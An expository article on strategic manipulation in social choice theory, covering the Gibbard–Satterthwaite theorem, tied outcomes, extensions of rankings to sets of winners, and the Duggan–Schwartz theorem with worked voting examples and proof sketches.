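# Manipulability of social choice rules when voters have incomplete information about each other's preferences

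## Voting rules, ties and the classical manipulation theorem

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a common decision. In its standard model, every voter submits a ranking of the alternatives, and a fixed rule picks the winner or winners. A voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking, for example by putting a stronger candidate first when their favourite has no chance. Theorists call this manipulation, without implying that it is wrong. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that, with three or more alternatives, every rule that always names a single winner can be manipulated, apart from rules that hardly anyone would accept. Their definition of manipulation assumes a voter who knows how everyone else will vote, but real voters seldom do. Later researchers have therefore asked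 how much manipulation is possible when voters know less, and when an election may end in a tie.

### Rankings, rules and winners

Let there be m alternatives and n voters, at least two of each. A ranking orders all the alternatives without indifference, and acb stands for the ranking with a first, c second and b third. A profile lists one ranking for every voter. Since m alternatives allow m! rankings, there are (m!)ⁿ profiles. A social choice correspondence assigns to every profile a non-empty set of winning alternatives. It is resolute if that set always has exactly one member.

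Many familiar rules work by points. Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori (2025), in *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information*, define a positional rule by a scoring vector (w₁, w₂, …, wₘ) with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₘ and w₁ > wₘ. An alternative earns w₁ points from each voter who ranks it first, w₂ from each voter who ranks it second, and so on down, and the alternatives with the highest total win. Four cases matter most:

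- Plurality has the vector (1, 0, …, 0), so only first places count.
- Borda has (m−1, m−2, …, 0), so each step up a ballot is worth one point.
- Negative plurality has (1, …, 1, 0) and elects whatever the fewest voters rank last.
- k-approval gives one point for each of the top k places. Plurality is the case k = 1 and negative plurality the case k = m−1.

Other rules compare the alternatives two at a time. The majority graph has an arrow from x to y whenever more than half of the voters rank x above y, and its weighted version adds the size of each majority. Reijngoud and Endriss (2012), in *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, use both graphs to model what an opinion poll might publish. Under the Copeland rule, an alternative's score is the number of pairwise contests it wins minus the number it loses. Under maximin, it is the number of voters who support the alternative in the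 contest where it has the least support. An alternative that wins all its contests is the Condorcet winner, but not every profile has one.

These rules can disagree even in a small election. Suppose voters 1 to 5 have the rankings abcd, acbd, bcda, cbda and dbca. The scores are as follows.

| Rule | a | b | c | d | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | {a} |
| 2-approval | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | {b} |
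| Borda | 6 | 10 | 9 | 5 | {b} |
| Negative plurality | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | {b, c} |
| Copeland | −3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | {b} |
| Maximin | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | {b} |

Plurality elects a, even though three of the five voters rank it last and it loses every pairwise contest by three votes to two. Under negative plurality, b and c tie because nobody ranks either of them last.

### Conditions on a rule

Theorists judge voting rules partly by general conditions such as unanimity and Pareto optimality. A rule is unanimous if x is the only winner whenever every voter ranks x first. It is Pareto optimal if y never wins when there is another alternative that every voter prefers to y. Pareto optimality implies unanimity, because if every voter ranks x first, they all prefer x to every other alternative, so none of the others can win.

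A positional rule satisfies unanimity if and only if w₁ is strictly greater than w₂. If every voter ranks x first, x gets n·w₁ points and no other alternative can get more than n·w₂. If w₁ = w₂, x and y tie when every voter ranks x first and y second. Negative plurality therefore fails unanimity when there are three or more alternatives. It also fails Pareto optimality, because y is a joint winner in this profile although every voter prefers x.

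A voting rule is anonymous if it treats voters equally, so that the result stays the same when they exchange ballots. It is neutral if it treats alternatives equally, so that swapping two alternatives on every ballot also swaps them in the result. All the rules in the table are anonymous and neutral. A dictatorship, by contrast, makes one fixed voter's top alternative the sole winner at every profile.

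### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A resolute rule is manipulable if, for some list of the other voters' ballots, a voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking instead of their true one. Otherwise, it is strategy-proof. Gori (2019), in *Manipulation of social choice functions under incomplete information*, states the theorem as follows: if there are at least three alternatives, every strategy-proof resolute rule that is defined on all profiles and lets every alternative win at some profile is a dictatorship.

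Each condition is needed. With two alternatives, majority rule with a fixed tie-breaking order is strategy-proof, anonymous and Pareto optimal, since a voter can lie only by voting for the alternative they like less. A rule that always elects *a* is also strategy-proof, but no other alternative can win.

The Borda election in the table can be manipulated. The winner is b, with 10 points to 9 for c. Voter 2, whose true ranking is acbd, prefers c to b. If voter 2 reports cadb instead, c gains a point and b loses one, so c wins by 10 to 9. This false ballot ranks b, the main rival to c, last, although voter 2 prefers b to d.

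In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), Gibbard derived the result from a broader theorem about game forms, which are games without utilities assigned to their outcomes. The theorem is that only a trivial game form guarantees every player a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do) for all possible utilities. Honest voting would be such a strategy under a strategy-proof rule.

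Nurmi outlines a more hands-on proof in *Reflections on the Significance of Misrepresenting Preferences*. It starts with two voters and three alternatives, shows that a strategy-proof rule under which every alternative can win must be Pareto optimal, works through all 36 profiles, and then extends the argument to more voters and alternatives. For example, suppose voter 1 reports abc and voter 2 reports bac. Both rank c below a, so the winner is a or b. Suppose it is a. If voter 2 instead reports bca, both voters rank c below b, so the winner is again a or b. It cannot be b, because then a voter 2 whose true ranking was bac could get b by reporting bca. So a wins, although voter 2 has ranked it last. Applying similar reasoning to the remaining profiles shows that voter 1 is a dictator. If b had won in the first profile, voter 2 would have been the dictator.

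### Why ties matter

The theorem covers only resolute rules. Nurmi points out that it therefore applies directly to very few voting systems, because most can end in a tie. Berzi and colleagues note that plurality, Borda and negative plurality are resolute only when there are two alternatives and an odd number of voters.

Anonymity and neutrality together can make ties unavoidable. Suppose there are two voters and two alternatives, one voter reports ab and the other ba, and an anonymous and neutral rule elects a alone. If a and b trade places on both ballots, b should become the sole winner by neutrality. But this is the same as the two voters exchanging ballots, so by anonymity a should still win alone. The same contradiction arises if the rule elects b alone, so it must elect both.

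The same thing happens in larger elections. Suppose r is a number from 2 to m that divides n, and the voters form r equal groups. The first group ranks r of the alternatives x₁x₂…xᵣ, the next ranks them x₂…xᵣx₁, and so on, and every voter ranks the remaining alternatives below these in the same order. Pareto optimality means that only these r alternatives can win. Renaming each of them as the next one, and xᵣ as x₁, only swaps the rankings among the groups, so by anonymity and neutrality, if one of them wins, they all do. Taking r = 2 shows that no rule can be resolute, anonymous, neutral and Pareto optimal when the number of voters is even.

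If there must be one winner, a tie-breaking rule has to give up either anonymity or neutrality. Breaking ties by a fixed order of the alternatives, such as alphabetical order, preserves anonymity but violates neutrality, since a would win the two-voter election only because of its name. Letting a chairperson decide preserves neutrality but violates anonymity. Much of the literature accepts the loss of neutrality. Reijngoud and Endriss, for instance, break all ties alphabetically.

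Fixed tie-breaking also affects what counts as manipulation. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, describes a plurality election in which voter 1 ranks a first, voter 2 ranks b first and voter 3's true ranking is cba. If voter 3 votes honestly, the three alternatives tie and alphabetical tie-breaking elects a, voter 3's last choice. If voter 3 votes for b instead, b wins. This gain depends on the tie-breaking order, because if c came first in that order, an honest vote would elect c, voter 3's first choice.

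If the tie is left unbroken, voter 3's honest vote leads to {a, b, c} and the lie leads to {b}. Voter 3 might prefer {b} for fear of a, or might prefer {a, b, c} to keep the chance of c. The ranking cba doesn't determine which, so to say whether voter 3 has manipulated, one needs an extension rule, which derives preferences over sets of winners from a ranking of single alternatives.

Considering only cases with a single winner before and after the lie would not solve the problem, because under plurality one voter acting alone can never replace a sole winner x with a sole winner y that the voter prefers. Such a voter does not rank x first, so no lie can take a point away from x. A lie can add at most one point to y, which can at best produce a tie. Yet in the five-voter election above, voter 5 (true ranking dbca) can change the outcome from {a} to {a, b} by voting for b, and since a is voter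 5's last choice, this looks very much like successful manipulation.

Conitzer and Walsh raise an objection to studying tied outcomes. Most elections need one winner in the end, and combining the original rule with whatever procedure picks that winner from the tied set gives a resolute rule, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. (If the procedure is a lottery, there are similar theorems for randomised rules.) This seems right for an election whose tie-breaking order everyone knows in advance. The objection is weaker when voters cannot tell how a tie will be resolved, as when a committee hands a shortlist to somebody else. Conitzer and Walsh accept that strategy-proofness results for tied outcomes can hold in that situation, provided voters respond to the uncertainty in a suitable way.

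### What the manipulator has to know

The other assumption is in the definition of manipulability. A rule counts as manipulable if there is even one list of the other voters' ballots for which a voter gets a better outcome by lying. To benefit from lying, the voter must know that this list is the actual one, or at least have good reason to think it is.

In the earlier Borda election, voter 2 gained by reporting cadb instead of acbd. If the other four ballots had been abcd, abdc, cbad and cdba, an honest ballot would have given a 10 points, c 9, b 8 and d 3, so voter 2's favourite, a, would have won. The false ballot would instead have made c win, by 10 points to a's 9. A voter who cannot tell these two situations apart therefore risks a worse result by misreporting.

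How much a voter needs to know to gain from a misreport depends on the rule. The political scientist Hannu Nurmi made this point in 1987, and Gori starts from it. Nurmi proposed ranking rules by the kind of knowledge a voter typically needs, with a rule counted as more vulnerable if less detailed knowledge is enough. Nurmi ranked plurality as the most vulnerable, because a voter only needs to know how many first places each alternative has. This is enough for voter 5 in the example above, since first places determine the plurality result for every ballot that voter 5 might cast. Nurmi ranked three rules as the least vulnerable because they typically require knowledge of the whole profile. These are plurality with runoff, where the two alternatives with the most first places meet in a second round; Hare's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places; and Coombs's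 rule, which eliminates the one with the most last places.

An election from Nurmi's later paper shows why first places are not enough under plurality with runoff. Eight voters rank abc, five cab and four bca. The runoff is between a and c, and c wins by 9 to 8. If two of the eight report bac, the first places become 6 for a, 6 for b and 5 for c. Now a meets b and wins by 11 to 6, so the two voters have swapped their worst result for their best. But keep the first places as they were and change the rest, so that the five rank cba and the four rank bac. Honesty now gives a the victory over c by 12 to 5, while the same lie sets up a runoff that b wins by 11 to 6. Someone who had seen only the first-place counts could not have known which of these elections was taking place. (Both voters have to take part, too: if only one lies, b merely draws level with c for the second place in the runoff.)

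Nurmi concluded that the mere fact that all these rules are manipulable has "very little practical bearing", because it hides large differences between them. That probably understates the theorem, which at least shows that searching for a perfect resolute rule is hopeless. The 1987 ranking of rules also relied on examples, without an exact measure of how much a voter knows. Gori argues that making the idea precise requires specifying what a voter can learn about the others' preferences, and then deciding when a voter who still considers several profiles possible has a real incentive to lie.

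## How a ranking of alternatives extends to sets of winners

An extension rule turns a voter's ranking into a relation "at least as good as" between non-empty sets of alternatives, such as the sets {a, b, c} and {b} that the cba voter had to compare in the three-voter election above. The only requirement is that {x} is at least as good as {y} exactly when the voter ranks x at least as high as y. The rule may compare all other pairs of sets in any way, and it may leave some of them undecided. In an undecided pair, neither set is at least as good as the other, whereas in a pair of equally good sets, each is at least as good as the other.

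Whether an extension is sensible depends on what a set stands for. In their survey *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) find six orderings of {x}, {y} and {x, y} that each make sense under some reading for a person who prefers x to y. If x and y are two unwelcome candidates who would both join a committee, {x, y} is the worst of the three. If the person will later choose from the set and values having options, {x, y} is the best. Tied elections are usually read as meaning that only one of the winners will take office or take effect, and that someone or something other than the voter picks it. If both x and y have some chance, {x} should then be better than {x, y}, and {x, y} better than {y}, but larger sets are harder to rank.

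### The Kelly, Fishburn and Gärdenfors extensions

Write x ≽ y if the voter ranks x above y or if x and y are the same alternative. X∖Y contains the members of X that are not in Y. Every set is at least as good as itself, and for two different sets X and Y the three best-known extensions work as follows:

- **Kelly:** X is at least as good as Y if x ≽ y for every x in X and every y in Y.
- **Fishburn:** X is at least as good as Y if x ≽ y for every x in X∖Y and every y in Y, and also for every x in X and every y in Y∖X.
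- **Gärdenfors:** if Y contains X, the condition is x ≽ y for every x in X and every y in Y∖X. If X contains Y, it is x ≽ y for every x in X∖Y and every y in Y. If neither contains the other, it is x ≽ y for every x in X∖Y and every y in Y∖X.

None of these extensions ranks two different sets as equally good, so a set that is at least as good as a different set is always better than it. The second extension is named after Fishburn because Gärdenfors showed that it is the weakest one that satisfies a list of axioms Fishburn had proposed.

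For a voter with the ranking abc, the extensions give these verdicts:

| Comparison | Kelly | Fishburn | Gärdenfors |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} with {a, b} | {a} better | {a} better | {a} better |
| {a, b} with {a, b, c} | undecided | {a, b} better | {a, b} better |
| {a, c} with {b} | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| {a, b} with {a, c} | undecided | undecided | {a, b} better |

Suppose a voter ranks a above b and b above c. Kelly's extension does not rank {a, b} against {a, b, c}, because b is in the smaller set, a is in the larger one, and the voter prefers a to b. Fishburn's extension ranks {a, b} higher because c, the only alternative the sets do not share, is below both a and b. It does not rank {a, b} against {a, c}, however, because that would require b to be above a. Gärdenfors's extension leaves out the shared alternative a and compares b with c, so it ranks {a, b} higher.

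Brandt and Brill note in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Strategyproofness of Irresolute Social Choice Functions* that Fishburn's extension includes every comparison that Kelly's makes, and Gärdenfors's includes every comparison that Fishburn's makes. This is because, to rank X at least as high as Y, Kelly requires x ≽ y for all pairs with x in X and y in Y, while Fishburn requires it for only some of those pairs. Gärdenfors has the same condition as Fishburn when one set contains the other, and requires only part of it otherwise. An extension that makes more comparisons gives a voter more ways to gain by lying, so a rule that is strategy-proof under Gärdenfors with full information is also strategy-proof under the other two.

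Three alternatives form seven non-empty sets and therefore 21 pairs of sets. Kelly's extension ranks 14 of these pairs, Fishburn's 16 and Gärdenfors's 18. The three pairs that even Gärdenfors's extension leaves unranked are {b} with {a, c}, {b} with {a, b, c}, and {a, c} with {a, b, c}. Ranking any of them requires comparing b with a gamble on a and c. The cba voter's choice is between {b} and {a, b, c}, so none of the three extensions determines whether that voter gains by lying. All three rank {a, b} above {a} for the dbca voter in the five-voter election, who changed the outcome from {a} to {a, b}, because a is that voter's last choice.

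### How little Kelly can compare

Two facts about the Kelly extension make later proofs much shorter. Berzi and colleagues prove both.

If X is better than Y, the two sets share at most one member. Suppose they shared two different alternatives, x and y. Since both would be in X and both in Y, Kelly's extension would require x ≽ y and y ≽ x, which is impossible in a strict ranking. The sets can share one member, which must be the worst in X and the best in Y. For example, with the ranking abc, {a, b} is better than {b, c}.

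If Y contains X and the two differ, they share all of X, so they are comparable under Kelly's extension only if X is a singleton. That one alternative must also be the best or the worst member of Y, which is why {b} and {a, b, c} are not comparable.

Two sets that each contain at least m/2 + 1 of the m alternatives share at least two, so a voter can never compare them under Kelly. *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (Brandt, 2010) points out that a rule that always elects more than m/2 + 1 alternatives is therefore strategy-proof under Kelly, however strangely it behaves otherwise. Strategy-proofness under Kelly is thus of much value only in a rule that often elects small sets.

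### What the voter believes about the tie-break

*Choosers as extension axioms* (Erdamar and Sanver, 2008) connects the rules for extending a ranking to sets with a voter's beliefs about how one winner is picked from a set. A chooser is a function that picks one member from every set. A voter considers some class of choosers possible, and regards set X as at least as good as set Y if every chooser in the class picks something from X at least as good as what it picks from Y. The fewer choosers the voter considers possible, the more pairs of sets the voter can compare.

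If the voter rules out no chooser, the result is the Kelly extension. Some chooser picks the voter's worst member of X and best member of Y, so X is safe only if its worst member is at least as good as Y's best. Brandt and Brill describe the same belief in terms of chance, with a voter who has no idea which lottery will pick the winner.

This seems too cautious for {a, b} and {a, b, c} when a chairperson with a settled opinion breaks the tie, but it makes sense when another vote does. The larger set can turn out better only if the chooser picks b from {a, b} but a from {a, b, c}. Such a chairperson would not switch from b to a just because c was also available, but a committee might. Suppose its three members have the rankings bac, acb and cba. In a vote between a and b, b wins by two to one. If c is also available, the committee might first vote on b against c, which c wins, and then on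 c against a, which a wins. Erdamar and Sanver show that Kelly remains the right extension even if every chooser must meet a mild consistency condition, namely that if it picks x from each of two sets, it also picks x from their union. Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, mention a real case in which a second vote decides: if no candidate for US president wins an absolute majority, the House of Representatives chooses among the top three.

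The Fishburn extension fits a voter who knows that the chooser follows one fixed order of the alternatives, but not which order. To see this, suppose X is better than Y under Fishburn, and let t be the alternative in either set that comes first in the chooser's order. If t is in both sets, the chooser picks it from both. If t is only in X, the chooser picks it from X, and Fishburn guarantees that t is at least as good as anything in Y. If t is only in Y, everything in X is at least as good as t. The voter therefore never loses by having X. Conversely, if Fishburn's condition fails, some x in X is worse than some y in Y, and at least one of the two is not in both sets. An order that starts with that one and continues with the other makes the chooser pick x from X and y from Y. (Erdamar and Sanver call this extension the "Gärdenfors principle", so their terms need translating.)

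Brandt and Lederer also give a justification based on lotteries. A lottery picks the winner from the tied set, and each alternative's chance is proportional to a fixed weight that the voter does not know. Adding c to {a, b} then lowers the chances of a and b in the same proportion and gives the difference to c, which is worse for an abc voter whatever the weights are. But {a, b} and {a, c} remain undecided, because if b has a very large weight and c a tiny one, {a, b} almost always produces b and {a, c} almost always produces a.

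US officials sometimes settle tied state elections by drawing lots. If the odds are even, a voter who ranks a over b over c should prefer {a, b} to {a, c}, because a is equally likely to win from either set and the voter prefers b to c. Fishburn's extension leaves these two sets unranked. A voter may also know more about the chairperson than Fishburn's extension assumes. For example, the US Vice President breaks ties in the Senate, and senators can often predict which way. A voter who knows the chairperson's order can compare any two sets by comparing the alternatives the chairperson would pick from them.

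When a voter compares {a, b} with {a, c}, Gärdenfors's extension gives the answer that suits a fair draw. It is motivated by Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a decision maker ignores whatever two options have in common. Brandt and Brill report that no interpretation of this extension in terms of lotteries is known. A fair draw does not work as one once there are four alternatives. Suppose a voter with the ranking abcd compares {a, b, c} with {a, d}. The extension ignores a and ranks {a, b, c} higher, because b and c are both above d. But a fair draw gives a a one in three chance of winning from {a, b, c} and a one in two chance from {a, d}. If the voter's utilities for a, b, c and d are 10, 2, 1 and 0, the expected utilities are about 4.3 and 5, so {a, d} is better. Although a is in both sets, it is not a sure thing, because its chance of winning depends on how many alternatives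 it is tied with. Brandt and Brill also call the definition "discontinuous". Shared members matter when one set contains the other, but not when each set has a member that the other lacks.

### Best members, worst members and lexicographic rules

An optimist compares two sets by their best members, and a pessimist compares them by their worst. Both methods can compare any two sets, but they often rank different sets as equal. The optimist's comparison suits a voter who will personally break the tie, or who trusts that whoever does so has the same ranking. It is unsuitable when a fair draw breaks the tie, because an optimist is indifferent between an outright win for a and a tie between a and the worst alternative. The pessimist's comparison suits a voter who expects the tie to be broken by an opponent with the reverse ranking. In an election with ten alternatives, a pessimist would rather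 have the ninth-best for certain than a coin toss between the best and the tenth-best, which few people would consider good judgement if they knew the coin was fair.

If X is better than Y under Fishburn, neither the optimist nor the pessimist prefers Y, and at least one of them strictly prefers X. Any member of X that is not in Y is above everything in Y, so its presence gives X the better best member. Any member of Y that is not in X is below everything in X, so its presence gives Y the worse worst member. The sets differ, so at least one of these cases applies. *Manipulation and the Pareto Rule* (Feldman, 1979) uses this link to show that any rule that neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate is also strategy-proof under Fishburn. The argument does not carry over to Gärdenfors. With the ranking abcd, Gärdenfors puts {a, b, d} above {a, c, d}, although the two sets have the same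 best and worst members.

Lexicographic rules use further members to break the ties that the optimist and the pessimist leave. The simplest way is to compare worst members first and then best members, or the other way round. Leximin and leximax go through the whole set:

- **Leximin** compares the worst members, then the second-worst, and so on until it finds a difference. If one set runs out first, the larger set is better.
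- **Leximax** starts with the best members and works down. If one set runs out first, the smaller set is better.

The table compares their results for an abc voter with those for a voter who expects a fair draw. "Undecided" in the last column means that the answer depends on the voter's utilities.

| Comparison | Optimist | Pessimist | Leximax | Leximin | Fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} with {a, b} | equal | {a} | {a} | {a} | {a} |
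| {a, b} with {a, b, c} | equal | {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, b} |
| {a, c} with {b} | {a, c} | {b} | {a, c} | {b} | undecided |
| {a, b} with {a, c} | equal | {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, b} | {a, b} |
| {a, c} with {a, b, c} | equal | equal | {a, b, c} | {a, c} | undecided |

A voter needs much the same beliefs to justify using a lexicographic rule as to justify using the simpler rule it refines, because the first difference between two sets decides which one the voter prefers, however unlikely that difference is to affect the final choice.

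Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that with six or more alternatives, no complete and transitive extension satisfies two conditions that look natural, dominance and independence. Under dominance, a set improves when it gains an alternative better than all its members, and gets worse when it gains one worse than all its members. Independence requires that if a set X is better than a set Y, adding the same new alternative to both leaves X at least as good as Y. Barberà and colleagues give a short proof of the theorem.

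The first step of the proof shows that every set must be exactly as good as the pair formed by its best and worst members. Take a set with members x₁ to xₙ, ordered from best to worst. Applying dominance repeatedly shows that {x₁} is better than {x₁, …, xₙ₋₁}. If xₙ is then added to both, independence implies that {x₁, xₙ} is at least as good as the whole set. The same argument, starting from {xₙ} and adding x₁, shows that the whole set is at least as good as {x₁, xₙ}.

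Now take the ranking abcdef and suppose {c} is better than {b, e}. Adding f makes {c, f} at least as good as {b, e, f}. Since only best and worst members count, {c, d, e, f} is then at least as good as {b, c, d, e, f}. This contradicts dominance, because b is better than everything in the smaller set. So {b, e} must be at least as good as {c}, and hence better than {d}. Adding a makes {a, b, e} at least as good as {a, d}, so {a, b, c, d, e} is at least as good as {a, b, c, d}. This also contradicts dominance, because e is worse than everything in the smaller set.

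Leximin satisfies dominance, so it has to break independence somewhere. It puts {b, c} above {c}, but after a joins both sets it puts {a, c} above {a, b, c}. Comparing worst members first and best members second also breaks it: {c} is better than {a, d}, yet {a, d, e} is better than {c, e}. (The survey cites a theorem that credits this rule with independence, which the example refutes.)

Dominance and independence are compatible if an extension may leave some pairs of sets unranked. Barberà and colleagues show that with four or more alternatives, only one transitive relation satisfies both conditions and depends only on the alternatives' positions in the ranking. Under this relation, X is at least as good as Y when X's best member is ranked no lower than Y's best and X's worst no lower than Y's worst. Like the Kelly, Fishburn and Gärdenfors extensions, it leaves {b} and {a, c} unranked relative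 to each other.

Independence is doubtful when a lottery picks the winner, which makes the impossibility less troubling. Suppose a voter's utilities for a, b and c are 10, 9 and 0, and each member of the set is equally likely to win. The voter prefers {a} to {a, b}, since the expected utilities are 10 and 9.5. Adding c to both sets reverses the preference, because b now reduces the risk of getting c. The expected utility is about 6.3 for {a, b, c} and 5 for {a, c}.

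### Comparison by expected utility

A voter who knows each alternative's chance of being chosen from a set of winners can calculate the set's expected utility, which under a fair draw is the average utility of its members. A ranking alone does not determine these utilities, so two voters with the same ranking can compare sets differently. Suppose two voters rank a above b above c, and both assign utility 10 to a and 0 to c, so that {a, c} averages 5. If the first assigns 9 to b and the second assigns 1, the first prefers {b} to {a, c} and the second prefers {a, c}.

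One extension rule counts X as better than Y only if X has higher expected utility for every utility function that fits the ranking. *Random Tie-breaking with Stochastic Dominance* (Meir, 2016) states this in terms of probabilities: for every j, X must give at least as high a chance as Y of a winner among the voter's top j alternatives, with a higher chance for some j. Neither {b} nor {a, c} is better than the other under this rule, because {a, c} has the higher chance of producing the top alternative, but {b} is certain to produce one of the top two.

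Whenever Fishburn's extension ranks X above Y, so does this test. Moving from Y to X drops the members found only in Y, which rank below the rest, and adds the members found only in X, which rank above the rest. Both steps raise the average. (If the sets share no members, everything in X ranks above everything in Y.) With three alternatives, the test ranks exactly the same pairs as Gärdenfors's extension. With four, each ranks a pair that the other leaves undecided. Gärdenfors's extension ranks {a, b, c} above {a, d}, and the fair-draw test ranks {a, c} above {b, d}.

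Feldman also considers a much looser test, under which X counts as better than Y if at least one utility function that fits the ranking gives X a higher expected utility. Under this test, {b} and {a, c} are each better than the other. One person could not coherently hold both preferences, but the test is useful for checking whether anyone with a given ranking might have a reason to lie.

A fair draw is the wrong model if a person will choose the winner from the set. A voter with the order abc who relies on even odds prefers {a, b} to {a, c}, but a chairperson with the order bac would pick b from {a, b} and a from {a, c}, so the voter would do better with {a, c}. If the odds are known but uneven, each alternative's utility can be weighted by its probability. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) similarly models preferences over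 sets by conditional expected utility, without a general extension rule. Expected utility can rank pairs such as {b} and {a, c}, but this requires assuming that the voter has definite utilities and a definite view of the odds. Brandt and Lederer worry about assuming too much, because several impossibility theorems for tied outcomes depend on an abc voter who would lie to change {a, c} into {b}, and quite possibly no actual voter has that preference.

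## What is impossible when voters know all the votes

A social choice correspondence is strategy-proof under an extension rule if no voter who knows every other ballot can, at any profile, lie and get a set of winners that the extension ranks above the set she would get by voting honestly. If the extension does not rank the two sets, the lie does not count as manipulation, so the theorems on this subject differ mainly in how many comparisons between sets they assume.

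Whether a rule can be manipulated sometimes depends on how voters compare two particular sets of winners. The Condorcet rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and all the alternatives otherwise. If three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab, each alternative loses one pairwise contest, so all three win. If voter 1 reports bac instead, b beats both rivals and wins alone. A pessimist with the ranking abc gains from this lie, because c can no longer win. But the Kelly, Fishburn and Gärdenfors extensions do not rank {b} against {a, b, c}, and the Condorcet rule is strategy-proof under all three.

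### The Duggan–Schwartz theorem

The best-known impossibility theorem for rules with ties comes from Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*. Some earlier generalisations of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem had assumed that all voters share the same beliefs about how a tie will be resolved. Duggan and Schwartz assume almost nothing about those beliefs. With three or more alternatives, no correspondence satisfies all four of their conditions:

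- **Citizens' sovereignty:** every alternative is among the winners at some profile.
- **Residual resoluteness:** there is only one winner if all voters but one share a ranking with x first and y second, and the remaining voter has either that ranking or the same one with x and y swapped.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no voter whose top alternative is the sole winner at every profile.
- **Non-manipulability:** no voter can lie and change the winners from X to Y in such a way that, whichever lottery picks from X and whichever lottery picks from Y, some utility function that fits the voter's true ranking gives Y the higher expected utility.

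Because the lotteries must give every winner some chance, the last condition holds exactly when neither an optimist nor a pessimist can gain by lying. If the best member of Y is better than the best member of X, a voter who cares enough about getting it prefers Y, since only Y gives it a chance. If the worst member of Y is better than the worst member of X, a voter who dreads the worst member of X enough prefers Y. If neither is true, the lottery over X can almost always pick its best member and the lottery over Y its worst, and then no utility function that fits the voter's ranking favours Y.

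Many authors state the theorem in the form Alan Taylor gave it in 2002. If every alternative is the sole winner at some profile, and neither optimists nor pessimists can gain by lying, then there is a voter whose favourite is always among the winners. Taylor calls this voter a weak dictator, and others call the voter a nominator.

A nominator has much less power than a dictator, whose favourite wins alone. There can therefore be only one dictator, but every voter can be a nominator under the omninomination rule, which elects every alternative that at least one voter ranks first. The rule is anonymous and neutral. An honest optimist gets the best possible result, and a pessimist cannot gain by lying, since a lie can only replace the voter's favourite with something worse. However, there can be many winners, because if a committee's members have twelve different favourites, the rule elects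 all twelve.

*Two Statements of the Duggan-Schwartz Theorem* (Ianovski, 2016) shows that the two versions are equivalent. Residual resoluteness turns a nominator into a dictator. Suppose the nominator ranks y first and x second, while everybody else ranks x first and y second. The winners must include y because the nominator ranks it first, and residual resoluteness allows only one winner, so y wins alone. An argument like the one below then extends this power to all profiles. Omninomination elects {x, y} in this situation, so it violates residual resoluteness.

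### Why there has to be a nominator

Taylor's version has a fairly short proof. The first step is to show that if x is the sole winner, it remains so when a voter changes their ballot without lifting anything above x. Suppose some other alternative y won after the change. If the old ballot ranked y above x, an optimist with that ranking would gain by making the change. If the old ballot ranked y below x, the new one does too, and a pessimist with the new ranking would gain by switching back to the old ballot. Since every alternative is the sole winner for some set of ballots, x must win alone whenever every voter ranks it first.

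Now suppose voter i is not a nominator, so that at some profile i's favourite, a, loses. Let w be any other alternative.

1. The other voters switch, one at a time, to ballots with w first and a last. This cannot make a win, or a pessimist with the new ranking would switch back.
2. Voter i switches to a ballot with a first and w second. Again a cannot win, or an optimist with i's old ranking would gain. Nothing below w can win either, because a pessimist could put w first, which would make the vote unanimous and elect w alone. So w is the sole winner.
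3. The others move a up to second place, which leaves w the sole winner. Then i moves w down to last place, keeping a first. An optimist would gain if this made a win, so a still loses.
4. No third alternative can win at this profile. To see why, start from i's new ballot and let everyone else rank a first too, so that a wins alone. Then let the others switch, one at a time, to w first and a second. If a switch let in anything below a, a pessimist would undo it. Only a and w can win, and a loses, so w wins alone.
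5. Since w is now i's last choice, any different result would please an optimist. So w wins alone whatever i reports.

The other n−1 voters can therefore elect w by all ranking it first. The same argument, starting from a profile where i has a different favourite that loses, shows that they can elect a the same way.

With three voters and no nominator, any two voters could thus elect their common favourite. If the three rankings start with abc, bca and cab, voter 1 could join voter 2 in ranking b first, and b would win alone. A pessimist must not gain from this, so the winners under honest voting cannot include anything voter 1 ranks below b. That leaves only a and b. Likewise, voter 2's ballot leaves only b and c, and voter 3's leaves only c and a. No alternative is on all three lists, so the rule would have no winner. With more voters, the same cycle with groups in place of single voters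 shows that smaller and smaller groups can elect their common favourite, until two groups with no common member both have this power.

Several other theorems assume conditions that prevent every voter from being a nominator. In *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer place two later impossibility theorems in this class. Jean-Pierre Benoît (2002) requires an alternative to win alone whenever at least n−1 voters rank it first, which omninomination does not guarantee. Sato's *On strategy-proof social choice correspondences* (2008, erratum 2009) also assumes conditions under which not all voters can be nominators, and it uses a stronger notion of strategy-proofness than Kelly's.

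### Voters who maximise expected utility

Omninomination is no longer strategyproof if voters have definite utilities and beliefs about the tie-break. Suppose voter 1 ranks abc, with utilities 10, 9 and 0, and the only other voter ranks c first. An honest vote leads to {a, c}, and a vote for b leads to {b, c}. If the draw is fair, the honest vote is better, with an expected utility of 5 rather than 4.5. But if voter 1 thinks that whoever breaks the tie is eight times as likely to pick b as c from {b, c}, and equally likely to pick a or c from {a, c}, then the expected utility is 8 for {b, c} and 5 for {a, c}, so voter 1 does better by voting for b.

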